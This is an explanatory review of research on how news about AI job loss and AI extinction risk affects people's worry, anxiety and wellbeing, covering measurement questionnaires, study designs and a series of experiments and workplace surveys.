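# How news of AI extinction risk and job loss affects people, and how to communicate AI risk responsibly

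## What people hear about AI risk and how its effects are measured

The two main warnings in news about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are that AI will replace people at work and that advanced AI will escape human control and might kill everyone. Researchers class the second as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual scenario starts with a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The scenario often involves superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

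Psychologists, psychiatrists and pollsters have begun to study how hearing about AI extinction risk and job loss affects people. Their findings are easy to misread because someone can believe a warning without being distressed by it, and people who are already frightened may seek out frightening news.

### Two kinds of coverage

News stories about jobs usually start from a number. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published on December 3, found that US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, up 71% from October and the most for any November since 2022. Employers attributed 28% of those cuts, or about 21,000, to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). The same data could also support a calmer story, because employers announced 41% fewer cuts over the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, and their hiring plans were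 up. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reported that in November, economists at Goldman Sachs still saw no "AI-driven layoff wave", though they expected AI to displace more workers after 2027.

Stories about extinction have no such monthly count behind them and rely on the authority of the people quoted. In September, Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that people in the AI industry say AI could "exterminate humanity within the decade". Many similar stories appeared that month. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), new warnings from the industry revived an old debate about whether advanced models could escape human control.

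*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) tracked how much the news discussed AI, whether each discussion implied optimism or pessimism about its future, and which hopes and concerns came up. These measures describe what newspapers print, but they don't show what readers felt or whether they read past the headline.

Extinction from AI and job loss are quite different threats. Losing a job to AI happens to a particular worker at a particular firm, and the worker can look for signs of it, such as whether the company has bought AI software or colleagues in the same role have gone. The worker can also learn the tools, save money or change trade, though none of these is sure to work. People have lost jobs to machines before, so there is some experience to reason from.

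Extinction would happen to everyone at once. It has no precedent, so nobody can check a forecast of it against past cases. People can observe related things, such as how AI systems behave in safety tests, but not the event itself. Almost nothing an individual does alone would noticeably change the odds. Any influence people have comes mostly through governments, companies and campaigns.

This contrast holds for most readers, but it has exceptions. Mass unemployment would also be a collective problem, and a few people work directly on preventing a loss of control. An old theory of stress explains why the contrast should matter.

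### Threat appraisal and coping

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) that stress depends on how people appraise events, not on the events alone. In primary appraisal, people judge whether anything they value is at stake. In secondary appraisal, they judge what can be done about it. Despite the names, neither has to come first. Stress arises when the stakes look high and the means of dealing with them look inadequate. Here, "threat appraisal" means both judgements together.

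Two translators may read the same article about layoffs and agree exactly on how likely AI is to replace translators. If one has savings and a second profession, and the other has a mortgage and has done nothing else for twenty years, the article will still affect them very differently because their secondary appraisals (their judgments of how well they could cope) differ.

People then try to cope with the threat. Lazarus and Folkman distinguished problem-focused coping, which acts on the threat, from emotion-focused coping, which manages the feeling. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping after studying men who were caring for partners with AIDS, many of whom found purpose and even good moments in a situation they could not fix. The worried translator might take a course in editing machine output (problem-focused), have a long talk with a friend or avoid the news for a week (emotion-focused),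 or decide that work was never the most important part of life (meaning-focused).

Someone frightened of extinction can also act on the problem, manage their feelings or avoid the subject, but they can do less alone than someone worried about losing a job. Folkman and others proposed that coping works best when it fits the situation, so that people act on what they can control and manage their feelings about what they can't. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. If it is roughly right, advice to make a plan could suit a reader of layoff news but be poor advice for a reader of extinction news, who may gain no control by planning. Turning off the news can be a sensible way to manage fear, but it can also keep people from facing a problem they could have solved.

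### Four outcomes that reports confuse

A headline that AI news "makes people anxious" could rest on any of four different measurements.

| Outcome | What it captures | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | How likely or serious a person judges a danger to be | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century?" |
| Worry | How often, and how insistently, thoughts of the danger come back | "In the past week, how often did you worry about AI?" |
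| Anxiety symptoms | Tension, restlessness and dread, whatever their cause | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" |
| Wellbeing | Life satisfaction, mood and mental health | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" |

The questions on risk perception and worry are examples, and pollsters word them in many ways. The anxiety and wellbeing questions come from standard questionnaires, the GAD-7 and the World Health Organization's WHO-5 respectively.

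People's estimates of a risk don't always match how much it distresses them. An AI researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think about it only at work, while a teenager might put it at 1% and lie awake. An accurate warning is meant to raise the estimate of someone who has underrated a danger, so a rise in risk perception is not by itself a harm. It isn't a success either if the estimate was already too high. Some worry prompts people to act, but a lot of it only causes distress.

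Anxiety symptoms and wellbeing overlap but are not the same thing. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the GAD-7, found that anxiety scores correlated at 0.75 with a separate measure of mental health (where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), but only at 0.46 with social functioning and 0.30 with physical functioning. Of 169 patients with severe anxiety scores, 99 did not have severe depression scores. A study that measures only anxiety can therefore miss other changes in wellbeing, and one that measures only life satisfaction can miss anxiety.

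### What the questionnaires contain

The best-known measure of fear about AI in particular is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022). It has 21 statements, and people rate each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* gives the breakdown, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* a sample from each part:

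- Learning, 8 items: "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious."
- Job replacement, 6 items: "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job."
- Sociotechnical blindness (fear of overlooking what AI does to people who depend on it), 4 items: "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent."
- AI configuration (fear of humanlike AI), 3 items: "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary."

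Total scores range from 21 to 147. The learning items can contribute up to 56 points, more than any other part, and none of the four parts is devoted to extinction. A confident programmer who is terrified of superintelligence and a retired teacher who finds chatbots baffling but has never thought about human extinction could both get middling scores. The job-replacement anxiety score by itself is the useful measure for news about jobs.

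The scale measures some risk perception along with fear. The sample item is about "someone's job", not the respondent's own, and "I am afraid that" can express fear but is also a common way of saying "I expect, unfortunately". A person who calmly predicts that AI will replace some workers might well tick 6. Each person tends to answer the items in a similar way (the internal consistency is 0.96, where 1 is the maximum), but that is little evidence of whether high scorers suffer.

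Versions of the scale also differ. The Turkish version in *Curriculum satisfaction and pre-service teachers' social–emotional competencies* has 16 items and a five-point scale, so its maximum score is 80, and a raw score of 70 on it means something quite different from a 70 on the Taiwanese version. No version has a score above which a person is considered ill. The psychiatrist Jo (2026) stresses in *Artificial intelligence anxiety* that AI anxiety is not a recognised diagnosis.

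The GAD-7 is a screening questionnaire for generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry, and none of its questions are about AI. People report how often seven problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, including "trouble relaxing" and "feeling afraid as if something awful might happen". Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 21. Spitzer and colleagues suggested thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

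A score of 10 or more on the GAD-7 is the usual cut-off for a probable case of generalized anxiety disorder. It is not a diagnosis, though reporters often treat it as one. Spitzer and colleagues compared the scores of 965 patients at US primary care clinics with telephone interviews by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. The interviewers diagnosed the disorder in 73 patients, and 89% of them, about 65 people, had scored 10 or more. But so had 18% of the 892 patients without the disorder, about 160 people. So only 29% of the high scorers had the disorder. Although the test is good, most of its positives are false because most people don't have the disorder.

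The share of high scorers also depends heavily on who fills in the form. It was 23% in those clinics, while *Using patient-reported outcome measures to assess psychological well-being* reports about 5% in the general population. If a survey finds that 15% of people who follow AI news score above 10, that result can't be interpreted without a comparison group of similar people who don't follow it.

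The WHO-5 consists of five positive statements about the past two weeks, which people rate from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Researchers often use it alongside the GAD-7, as in *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*. Both questionnaires cover the past two weeks, so they are poorly suited to measuring the effect of an alarming article someone has just read. Short experiments need questions about how people feel right now.

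### What each kind of study can show

An opinion poll estimates how many people hold a view at a given time. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% in a 2025 Pew Research Center poll. The two teams asked comparable questions of different samples, so the seven-point gap could come from the wording or the samples rather than a change in opinion. To show that opinion has changed over time, pollsters have to repeat the same question with the same method, and even then the results would not show what caused the trend.

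In a cross-sectional survey, researchers also question people once, but then look at which answers are correlated. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) related Americans' concern about AI to whether they had used a chatbot, how far they trusted science, their gender, and other factors. Such surveys are cheap and very common. They are good for finding out who is concerned but bad for finding out why, since a correlation between A and B may mean that A causes B, that B causes A, or that something else causes both.

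*P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that less lonely and less neurotic people took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) Gloom about AI may make people lonely, but it seems at least as likely that lonely, anxious people take a darker view of most things, including AI.

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly over months or years, so researchers can see whether someone's anxiety rose before or after they began reading more AI news. Comparing each person with themselves also removes the effect of stable differences such as temperament. Events that change both reading and anxiety can still distort the results. If an employer announces layoffs, its staff may read more about AI and become more anxious in the same week, even if the reading caused none of the anxiety.

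In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in temperament, job security and everything else, so a difference in answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the text. However, the experiment doesn't closely resemble the way people normally follow the news. Participants read one article, usually once, on a screen, because they are paid to, and they answer within minutes. Outside the study, they might see headlines on the subject for a year, and some would never have clicked on the story.

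### How a correlation can appear when the news did nothing

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are anxious by temperament and average 10 on the GAD-7. The other 800 average 4. Suppose also that AI news has no effect on anyone's anxiety, but 60% of the anxious adults follow it daily, compared with 20% of the rest.

The daily readers are then 120 anxious people and 160 others, with an average score of (120 × 10 + 160 × 4) / 280, or about 6.6. The remaining 720 adults are 80 anxious people and 640 others, with an average of (80 × 10 + 640 × 4) / 720, or about 4.7. A cross-sectional survey would correctly show that daily readers of AI news score 40% higher for anxiety than the other adults, but the headline "AI news is making us anxious" would be false.

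If the researchers had recorded temperament, they could have compared readers and non-readers with the same temperament. Anxious readers and anxious non-readers both average 10, so the difference would have disappeared. But researchers never record everything that matters, so this kind of adjustment helps without settling the question. An experiment would settle it. If 500 of the adults were randomly assigned to read AI news and 500 to read something else, each group would contain about 100 anxious people and average about 5.2. The experiment would correctly show that reading AI news has no effect in this town.

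Both processes could easily happen at once, with anxious people seeking out the news and the news making them somewhat more anxious. The example shows only that either process would produce the same correlation.

### How large is an effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation. This is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by that spread:

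effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a standardized difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. In the imaginary town, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, the gap between readers and non-readers is 1.9 / 4.6, or roughly 0.4. The size of a difference is not evidence about its cause. The news caused none of this gap, though many journals would publish it as a respectable effect.

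Correlations can also be expressed in standard deviations. Jo cites a cross-sectional study of 217 Romanian adults in which people one standard deviation higher in stress about AI technology were, on average, about a third of a standard deviation higher in anxiety. Differences in that stress accounted for about 12% of the differences in anxiety, and the study could not show whether the stress or the anxiety came first.

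Small effects are harder to dismiss when the audience is huge. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the GAD-7 is about one point, which few people would notice in themselves. But if 5% of a population scored above the cut-off and everyone's score rose by that amount, the share above the cut-off would rise to about 7.4%, an increase of nearly half. This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they do only loosely. The shift would also have to last and reach everyone, and an experiment that measures feelings five minutes after people read one article can't show that it would do either.

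## How news of AI replacing jobs affects readers

In at least eight experiments since 2022, researchers randomly assigned people to read texts about AI or robots taking jobs. The texts tended to make people more concerned about employment in general. Effects on people's fears for themselves were less consistent, and none of the experiments showed lasting distress.

### Does a nearer date frighten people more?

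In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group read a different date for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning roughly human-level AI: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

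UC Merced's press article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast, and not the 2026 one, significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) adds that the three texts taken together did raise concern about technological unemployment, though they didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The press article describes people given shorter timelines as "slightly more anxious", but the abstract, which is the safer guide, reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

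Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. This is plausible, because someone who read in March 2024 that machines might replace nurses within two years could think of the nearest hospital and dismiss the idea. However, UC Merced notes that the study did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

The respondents' ages also weaken the credibility explanation. Someone who was 31 in 2024 will be 67 in 2060, so most of the adults in the survey could expect to be retired or close to it by then. Even if they believed the date, they had little reason to fear for their own jobs. If credibility explains the extra worry, that worry should be concentrated among the youngest adults, or be about children and society rather than oneself.

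People may also have already heard forecasts for 2026 or 2030 and been as worried as those forecasts would make them. But the control group had presumably heard the same forecasts, and anyone who already expected human-level AI by 2030 should have found a forecast of 2060 reassuring.

The simplest explanation is chance. Suppose that all three texts really raised worry by the same small amount, 0.1 standard deviations. With about 610 people in each group, a difference from the control group has to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant (larger than chance alone would usually produce). Each text would then miss that threshold more often than not, and roughly one such study in four would find exactly one of the three texts significant. Pooling the three groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, so the combined effect would be significant more often than not. Menon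 and Zhang's results fit this pattern, with a significant effect for only one of the texts and for the three combined.

To show that the date matters, a study would have to find that the 2060 readers were significantly more worried than the 2026 readers, not just more worried than the control group. Until one does, writers have no good reason to think that distant dates alarm readers more than near ones. A follow-up could also ask how believable readers found the forecast. The effect of the date may have changed since 2024, because employers now blame AI for thousands of job cuts a month and a near date is easier to believe.

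### Other people's jobs and one's own

The largest experiment separates fear for society from fear for oneself. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, and others read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

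Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses in their reasons by 12.1 points. The balanced statement raised both shares by about half as much, and the optimistic one lowered each by just under 3 points.

Participants also estimated their own chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years. The groups did not differ significantly, and if anything the statements made people slightly more hopeful. With samples this large, the experiment would probably have detected a change of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Reading that AI would destroy jobs made people more likely to mention job losses, but it did not make them more likely to expect to lose their own job.

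The 12-point rise may overstate how much people's minds changed. Participants had to answer questions about the statement's content correctly before they could continue, and they were asked for reasons straight afterwards, so some may just have repeated what they had read. The effect also came mostly from people who had started out optimistic about AI and work. People who already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as 66% of the control group did, had less to learn from a gloomy text.

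The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers. In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, the statement presented both a threat and a way of coping with it, which ordinary layoff stories seldom do. This may partly explain why readers didn't become more afraid for themselves.

In contrast, students became less confident about their own futures in an experiment from the spring of 2023. Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, gave 716 US students one of two texts adapted from a magazine article, which differed only in the last paragraph. ChatGPT would be "a powerful tool for many workers" in the optimistic version and would "destroy what once looked like automation-proof jobs" in the pessimistic one. Before and after reading, students estimated the chance that their starting salary would be above $59,600, the median for US graduates.

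*Good news, bad news, and students' views about the impact of ChatGPT* (2025), an economist's summary of the published version, reports that the students who read the bad news lowered their estimates by 10% on average. Those who read the good news lowered theirs by 4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These percentages are relative, so a 10% cut takes a student from a 60% chance to 54%. The salary that students expected in dollars did not change in either group. Huseynov suggests that students were unsure how changes in AI would affect pay.

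The bad news may not have caused the whole 10% fall, because no group in this experiment read a neutral text. Answering the same question twice, or reading the shared opening about machines automating creative work, could have lowered both groups' estimates. Only the difference between the groups, about 6 points, measures the effect of tone.

Students also rated their feelings about their future earnings from −10 (pessimistic) to 10 (optimistic). Both groups were slightly optimistic on average, with the bad-news group at 1.65 and the good-news group at 2.29. The difference is about 0.13 standard deviations, less than researchers usually call small. Huseynov counted it as significant using a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, which is above the conventional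 5% cut-off for significance.

Huseynov also concluded that students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics overreacted to bad news compared with good. The analysis compared each student's change of mind with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would recommend:

log-odds after reading = δ × log-odds before reading ± β × log(0.76 / 0.24)

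The sign is plus for good news and minus for bad. The weight δ measures how much students kept their earlier view, and β measures how strongly they responded to the text, where a β of 1 matches Bayes' rule. For students outside the sciences, β was 0.86 for bad news and 0.27 for good news. For science students, it was 0.49 for bad news and 0.38 for good news, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

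This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.76 is a fact-checking outlet's grade for the magazine, not the probability that an article correctly predicts a student's salary. The calculation also included only 476 of the 716 students, because it left out anyone whose views moved against the text they read, such as those who grew more confident after bad news. Excluding them makes both texts look more persuasive. The study also fell short of the 1,100 students planned in its registration, *AI and Labor Market*, in the AEA RCT Registry.

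In an older experiment, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 US workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About half then saw a figure for their own occupation, calculated from other workers' guesses in a 2020 survey. Those shown a higher risk than they had guessed wanted higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, and became more inclined to join a union, but not to retrain or change occupation.

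Even workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess raised the average income tax rate they preferred by only 4 points. Still, a figure for their own occupation changed workers' policy views, while Menon and Zhang's general forecasts did not. Golin and Rauh measured what people wanted and intended to do, so their results don't show whether workers who got bad news were also more distressed.

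### Stories in which AI takes control

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a 2026 preprint, tested whether stories alone can make people fear losing their jobs to AI. In a randomized experiment with 314 people, stories that stressed AI's control over humans increased job-replacement anxiety, even after adjusting for differences in people's general confidence in themselves.

The effect depended on how useful readers thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. This makes sense because an employer would replace people with a system that works even if staff found it hard to use. Finding AI useful could plausibly strengthen or weaken the effect, since a reader who does may think AI can do the job alone, or may expect to keep the job and do it better.

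In a survey of 1,189 people, also reported in the preprint, job-replacement anxiety was associated with the belief that AI has control over humans, and perceived usefulness again mattered. Unlike the experiment, the survey can't show that the belief caused the anxiety.

The preprint presents its experiment as the first causal evidence that job-replacement anxiety can arise in this way, but a similar experiment with robots had been done four years earlier. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Kai Chi Yam and colleagues randomly assigned 343 parents of students in Singapore to read an article about robots in business, a general article about robots or an unrelated article. Parents who read about robots in business felt less secure in their jobs than either of the other groups. The comparison with the general article shows that the effect depended on reading about robots in the workplace, not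 just about robots.

The preprint's results suggest that readers may not separate warnings about jobs from warnings about loss of control. Someone who reads about AI taking over from people may then worry about work, even if the article never mentions layoffs.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment used for comparison. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, 270 Chinese participants read either "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?". A difference between those groups could come from the reassurance as easily as from the threat. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) has the same problem. It reports nationally representative experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States.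 People who read about AI as a replacement for workers trusted democracy less, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than people who read about AI as a creator of jobs. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from reading about replacement and how much from reading about job creation.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Battiston and colleagues invited people to sign a petition about AI, and their result seems to point the other way. Compared with reading nothing, reading the optimistic statement made people 3 points less willing to sign any petition and reading the balanced one made them 3.5 points less willing, while the pessimistic one made no significant difference. But signing a particular petition is a narrower act than engaging with politics, and the pessimistic statement included a politician's promise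 to help. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes that Granulo and colleagues did not test the psychological mechanism behind their result, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Sample size explains more of the pattern than it might seem to. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that would count as significant is roughly

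1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. The table applies this to six of the experiments, assuming groups of equal size except in the two that used politicians' statements and ChatGPT news.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians' statements, three countries | 2,650 and 3,304 | 0.05 |
| Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060 | 610 | 0.11 |
| AI replacing or creating jobs, UK | 601 | 0.11 |
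| Good and bad ChatGPT news | 356 and 360 | 0.15 |
| Stories of AI in control | 157 | 0.22 |
| Robots in business, Singapore | 114 | 0.26 |

The experiments at the bottom of the table most clearly raised people's fears about work, perhaps because they used more frightening texts or asked more sensitive questions. But a small experiment gets a significant result only if it happens to find a fairly large difference, so its published effect tends to exaggerate the true one. The finding about stories of AI in control needs a larger replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

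The date of each experiment may also matter. More than a quarter of Huseynov's students had never used ChatGPT, so a paragraph about it could tell them something new. Many readers now have their own experience with AI, so a short text may affect them less. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers' fear of losing their job to AI rises with the hours they spend using it.

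### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured only immediate reactions, so they don't show whether any harm lasts. Half of the students in Huseynov's study, for example, finished it in about four minutes, including both rounds of questions.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the main survey. By then, which statement participants had read made no detectable difference to their policy views. But only about a quarter of the original sample took part, and in the meantime Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed. Either event could have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs attributed to a fictional politician. The follow-up also did not test whether fear had lasted.

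Reading such texts regularly could still be harmful, even though the effect of a single text fades. About 40% of the people in the follow-up had read at least one article or blog post on automation or AI, and many readers now see such stories every week. To test whether regular exposure does harm, researchers would have to vary how much people read over weeks or months, then measure anxiety symptoms and wellbeing some time after the last article, using questionnaires such as the GAD-7 and the WHO-5. Experiments so far have mostly measured beliefs, worry about jobs and political attitudes.

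## How the prospect of replacement affects workers and students

More than a quarter of American workers now worry that AI or other technology will make their jobs obsolete. In many surveys, workers and students with this fear also report more anxiety, depression and exhaustion. Studies with stronger designs find smaller effects, and some suggest that the way AI changes people's work contributes more to these problems than the fear of losing their jobs.

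### How common the fear is

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 30% of employed adults in March were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. The margin of error for employed adults was 4.3 percentage points. If it was similar in 2025, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 6 points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar rise in a Gallup poll, in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

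Most of this concern is mild. Only 10% of Quinnipiac's employed respondents were very concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all. Fewer people expect to lose their job soon than worry about it. In February, Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees, and 18% thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3% or 4% have thought it very likely (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*).

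These figures are consistent, because people can sensibly worry about something they think unlikely. But a journalist can choose the 30% to alarm readers or the 3% to reassure them.

People are much more pessimistic about the job market than about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in 2025. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reported that 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, the share was 73%, up from 61% in 2024. The news experiments found the same gap between fear for society and fear for oneself. This gap can be realistic. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of the people who expected to keep theirs.

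### Surveys that link the fear to distress

The polls measured risk perception and worry, not anxiety symptoms or wellbeing. Researchers usually study the connection by correlating answers to a questionnaire about AI with answers to one about mental health, and they nearly always find a link. A review of such research, *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, concluded that workers who are more aware that AI could replace them consistently report more stress and lower wellbeing. However, most of the studies share the same weaknesses, which makes their agreement less convincing.

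In a typical study, *The Association between Artificial Intelligence Awareness and Employee Depression* (Xu, Xue and Zhao, 2023), 321 Chinese employees rated statements about AI, one of which began "I am personally worried about my future". About two weeks later, they rated statements about exhaustion and depression, such as "I have felt lonely". Those who worried more about AI also reported more depression. The two-week gap makes it less likely that a passing bad mood affected both sets of answers, but Xu and colleagues measured depression only once, so they couldn't tell whether the depression came before the worry. People who worry about everything would also score high on both AI worry and depression.

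Studies sometimes measure perceived threat from AI and employment anxiety with almost the same questions. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,595 students at a Chinese university. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived threat scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher on employment anxiety, a very large association for psychology. But the threat questions included "I worry that my major is easily replaceable by AI", and the anxiety questions included "Thinking that AI may replace my job makes me anxious". A student who strongly agreed with one would be unlikely to disagree with the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes threat and anxiety hard to tell apart.

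Other surveys suggest that fear of replacement is only part of the stress people associate with AI. *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (Lițan, 2025), the Romanian study that Jo cited, asked 217 participants about five sources of stress, including job insecurity. Anxiety had a correlation of 0.23 with job insecurity, 0.27 with having to work harder and faster, and 0.30 with being permanently connected to the technology. In a sample this small, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no reason to single out job loss.

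*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* used data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Those with more exposure to AI systems, automated tracking and task allocation at work had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The data didn't support the paper's hypothesis that a feeling of threat explained this. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* found better mental health among Chinese factory workers where AI was in use in 2018, partly because their working environment had improved. Both studies were cross-sectional, so they are no better at showing causes than the studies with more negative findings. But they show that correlations between AI at work and distress depend on the job and the kind of AI.

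### Comparing workers with themselves

Gallup surveyed the same US workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. This let Makridis compare times when workers thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job with times when the same workers didn't. When they had this fear, their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher, their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

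As in any panel study, a gloomy temperament can't explain these differences, but a bad year at work could. Burnout could also lead to fear of replacement, if exhausted workers begin to doubt they can keep up.

Even if the fear caused the whole difference in burnout of 0.18 standard deviations, only about 19% of workers had it in early 2026, so it would have raised average burnout across the workforce by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.19 × 0.18). The rise in fear since 2025, from 15% to 18%, would account for only about 0.005 standard deviations. Any harm would fall on the minority who are afraid, and some of them may be suffering far more than the group's average.

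### German workers in occupations exposed to AI

The German research avoids asking people how they feel about AI. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used a survey that followed German households from 2000 to 2020, and compared workers in occupations where AI could do more of the work with workers in other occupations. AI adoption picked up around 2015, so they could look at both groups before and after. Their main method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

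effect = (change among exposed workers) − (change among other workers)

Suppose exposed workers' life satisfaction fell from 7.3 to 7.2 out of 10, while other workers' rose from 7.0 to 7.1. The estimated effect would be the difference between these changes, −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, even though the exposed workers would still be more satisfied than the others.

This subtraction removes any permanent difference between the occupations, along with the effects of events that affected both groups equally, such as a national recession. The result would still be wrong if something other than AI had affected only the exposed occupations after 2015, but this is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends before AI spread. In the 2023 draft of *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella also classified people by their first occupation, so that the results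 would not be distorted if unhappy workers left exposed occupations and only contented ones remained.

The results changed between the draft and the published paper. IZA's summary of the draft, *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (2023), reported that workers exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about job security and money. It reported no effect on mental health, anxiety or depression. The published paper, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), found no sizeable harm to mental health or wellbeing, including life and job satisfaction (The Debrief, 2025). If anything, physical health had improved, perhaps because jobs had become less strenuous.

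Writers should therefore stop citing this research as evidence that AI makes workers less satisfied. In both versions, AI had no detectable effect on mental health. However, the data end two years before ChatGPT's release, and many workers in "exposed" occupations had probably never used AI or thought much about it. The study is good evidence that the arrival of earlier kinds of AI did not cause widespread distress in Germany, but it can't show how a translator or programmer feels in 2026.

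### Finnish workers who use AI

*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) found in Finnish survey data that using AI at work raised the probability that a worker reported stress by 4.4 percentage points. This was a 25.6% increase, which implies that stress rose from about 17% of workers to about 22%. The increase did not come from the fear of losing work.

The study used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each worker was to use AI from their recorded characteristics, then compares users with non-users who were about equally likely to use it. If AI users were mostly young people in demanding office jobs, who would have been stressed anyway, matching would compare them with non-users who were also young and in demanding office jobs, rather than with the average Finn. But matching can't adjust for anything the survey didn't record. For example, ambitious people may both take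 up AI and work unpaid evenings, and overloaded people may turn to AI for relief.

AI users did more unpaid work and were more intensely absorbed in their work, but they did not feel less secure in their jobs. Dang and Huynh conclude that the extra stress came from harder work rather than fear of displacement. The stress was concentrated among men, union members, people who didn't supervise others and employees of medium-sized workplaces. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* cites an analysis of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers that also found AI increased the speed, density and complexity of work.

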